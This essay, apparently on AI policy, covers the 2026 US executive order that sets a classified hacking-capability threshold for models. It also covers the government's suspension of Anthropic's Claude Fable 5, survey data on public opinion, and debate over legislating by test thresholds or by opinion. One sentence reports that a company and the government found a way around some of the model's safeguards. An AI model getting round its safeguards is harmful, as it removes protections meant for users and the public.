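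Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to its text, the order creates no mandatory licence. It doesn't name Mythos Preview or cite any test result.

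The government soon went beyond this voluntary system. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, a version of the model with added safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it suspended access for everyone. Forrest mentions news reports that a company and the government had found a way around some of the safeguards. The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

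The general public's view of AI hardly moved during these events. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey that ended on 20 March, before the leak, with one that began on 16 June, four days after the suspension. The share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 40%, well within the margin of error. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Among the 1,241 of the second survey's 1,320 respondents who had also answered the first, opposition rose by 12.5 points. This was a conversion effect, since the same people changed their minds, but it concerned data centres near their homes, while officials were worried about hacking.

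The mood among officials and security specialists was therefore what mattered in this case. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), technology policy analyst Adam Thierer described a "vibe shift" in the administration and suggested that the priority had become taking down Anthropic. The White House had already banned Claude from military use in March, after Anthropic tried to limit its use in surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. But the request to OpenAI suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation.

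Later evidence supported the worry about hacking. For example, the two Astra models succeeded against the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. This doesn't show that suspending Fable 5 was justified, because the government published no evidence for the suspension.

The wider policy has lasted longer than the suspension. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reported that officials had finalised the framework for reviewing models in early August but had not published it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

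Forecasters had expected government restrictions to come later. In a LEAP survey that closed on 10 June, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of a model on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The suspension came two days after the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models, though many people reading the news would have said it did.

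### Measured thresholds or public opinion

Many supporters of tying legal duties to measured thresholds argue that opinion changes faster than legislators can work. Nvidia's shares fell and recovered in about three weeks, while the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, became law only in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of product that the first draft had barely considered. If a law sets out in advance which test results trigger which duties, nobody has to invent the duties in the middle of a scare. Anthropic made a similar argument about its own suspension when it called for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

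Thresholds also go out of date. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose the computing power needed to get the same result falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, matching a model that just reached the threshold in 2023 would take only 1/27 of the calculations, so the company would not have to report the new model. A threshold based on test results avoids this problem but runs into another when models reach the top of the test, as they did with METR's tasks. Similarly, the think tank AEI's *A new AI model just changed the cybersecurity game* objects to Hassett's comparison with drugs because drug regulators deal with stable, well-understood products, while AI systems keep changing.

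Someone also has to choose the numbers, and the choice is political because no test could determine how many days of early access the government should get. The May draft of Trump's order gave it up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order set the period at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Supporters of a larger role for public opinion add that a government can't learn from measurements which risks people are willing to accept. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's long-run economic effects mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. A better test of capability would leave most of that disagreement in place. The paper also found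 that only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee, while the general public supported one, along with a basic income and retraining. The public may be wrong about the costs of these policies, but voters have a right to be heard on how much security to give workers.

Their other argument is that laws mostly pass in moments of attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have prepared, and politics, which includes the national mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, so advocates need to have a proposal ready. The Mythos case fits this well, because work on testing models already existed inside the government and the announcement led officials to speed it up. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by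 Anthony Downs, had already described how such a window closes. The public becomes alarmed about a problem, learns what a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. But Downs noted that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive it.

When a shift in opinion makes new policy possible, bad measures can pass as easily as good ones, and haste can leave them flawed. The 12 June suspension affected every user of the model because nobody had worked out how to apply it to foreigners alone.

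In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that American policy between 1935 and 1979 usually moved in the same direction as opinion, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. Concern about AI has lasted since 2023, but Jain's poll shows that the issue isn't prominent, so officials have had more freedom to follow their own views.

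Opinion also responds to policy. Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), a study of American attitudes to government spending:

demand for more regulation = preferred level − current level

Wlezien's model predicts that if the government regulates more and the public's preferred level stays the same, demand for further regulation should fall. The June 2026 order allows a rough test. In Annenberg surveys, the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% before the order and 68% after it. The rise could be due to chance, but it was not the predicted fall. People may not have heard of a voluntary scheme whose details were secret, or the Mythos news may have raised the level of regulation they wanted.

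Launch-week reviews, share prices and forum anger change too quickly to guide legislation. That objection is much weaker for representative surveys, which have found more concern than excitement about AI for years. In September 2026, 64% of Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Legislators can reasonably use such stable opinion to decide what a law should protect, and use tests to decide which models it covers.

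### Designs that allow for changing opinion

A law can require officials to review it on fixed dates, regardless of opinion at the time. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, tells the European Commission to check its lists of banned and high-risk uses once a year and to report on the whole law every four years from August 2029. The four-year interval is a weakness because, at METR's historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, time horizons grow about 125-fold in that time. The yearly check is more frequent, but it requires the Commission only to consider changes.

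A government that wants to respond to public opinion can reduce false alarms by waiting until a change has lasted. Suppose a quarterly survey has a margin of error of 3 points, and officials agree to act if concern rises 3 points above its usual level. Even if opinion never changes, chance will push a single reading that high about 2.5% of the time, so there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm over three years. If officials wait for two high readings in a row, that chance falls to about 0.7%, but they respond to real changes one quarter later.

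The Annenberg survey is a good model because it interviews mostly the same people and can show who changed their mind. It can't show why, because its two waves were about four months apart and dozens of events besides Mythos happened in between. People also can't have a considered opinion about what companies and governments keep hidden. After an incident at OpenAI, Coleman (2026) wrote in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the public had little basis for an informed view because details were still emerging weeks later.

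**Duties tied to independent evaluation.** The June 2026 order is the closest the United States has come to such a duty, since the National Security Agency, not the developer, decides whether a model exceeds the threshold. But developers take part voluntarily, so the order imposes no duty on them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that approval has become compulsory in practice, given how the government treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. Publishing it would make the government's treatment of a model easier to challenge, but it would also give attackers some idea of what the government fears.

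Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory licence without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also recommends legislation, because the next president can easily undo an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The government's AI testing centre, which had taken shape under Biden's order, survived under a new name. According to AEI, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft in May 2026, in addition to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic.
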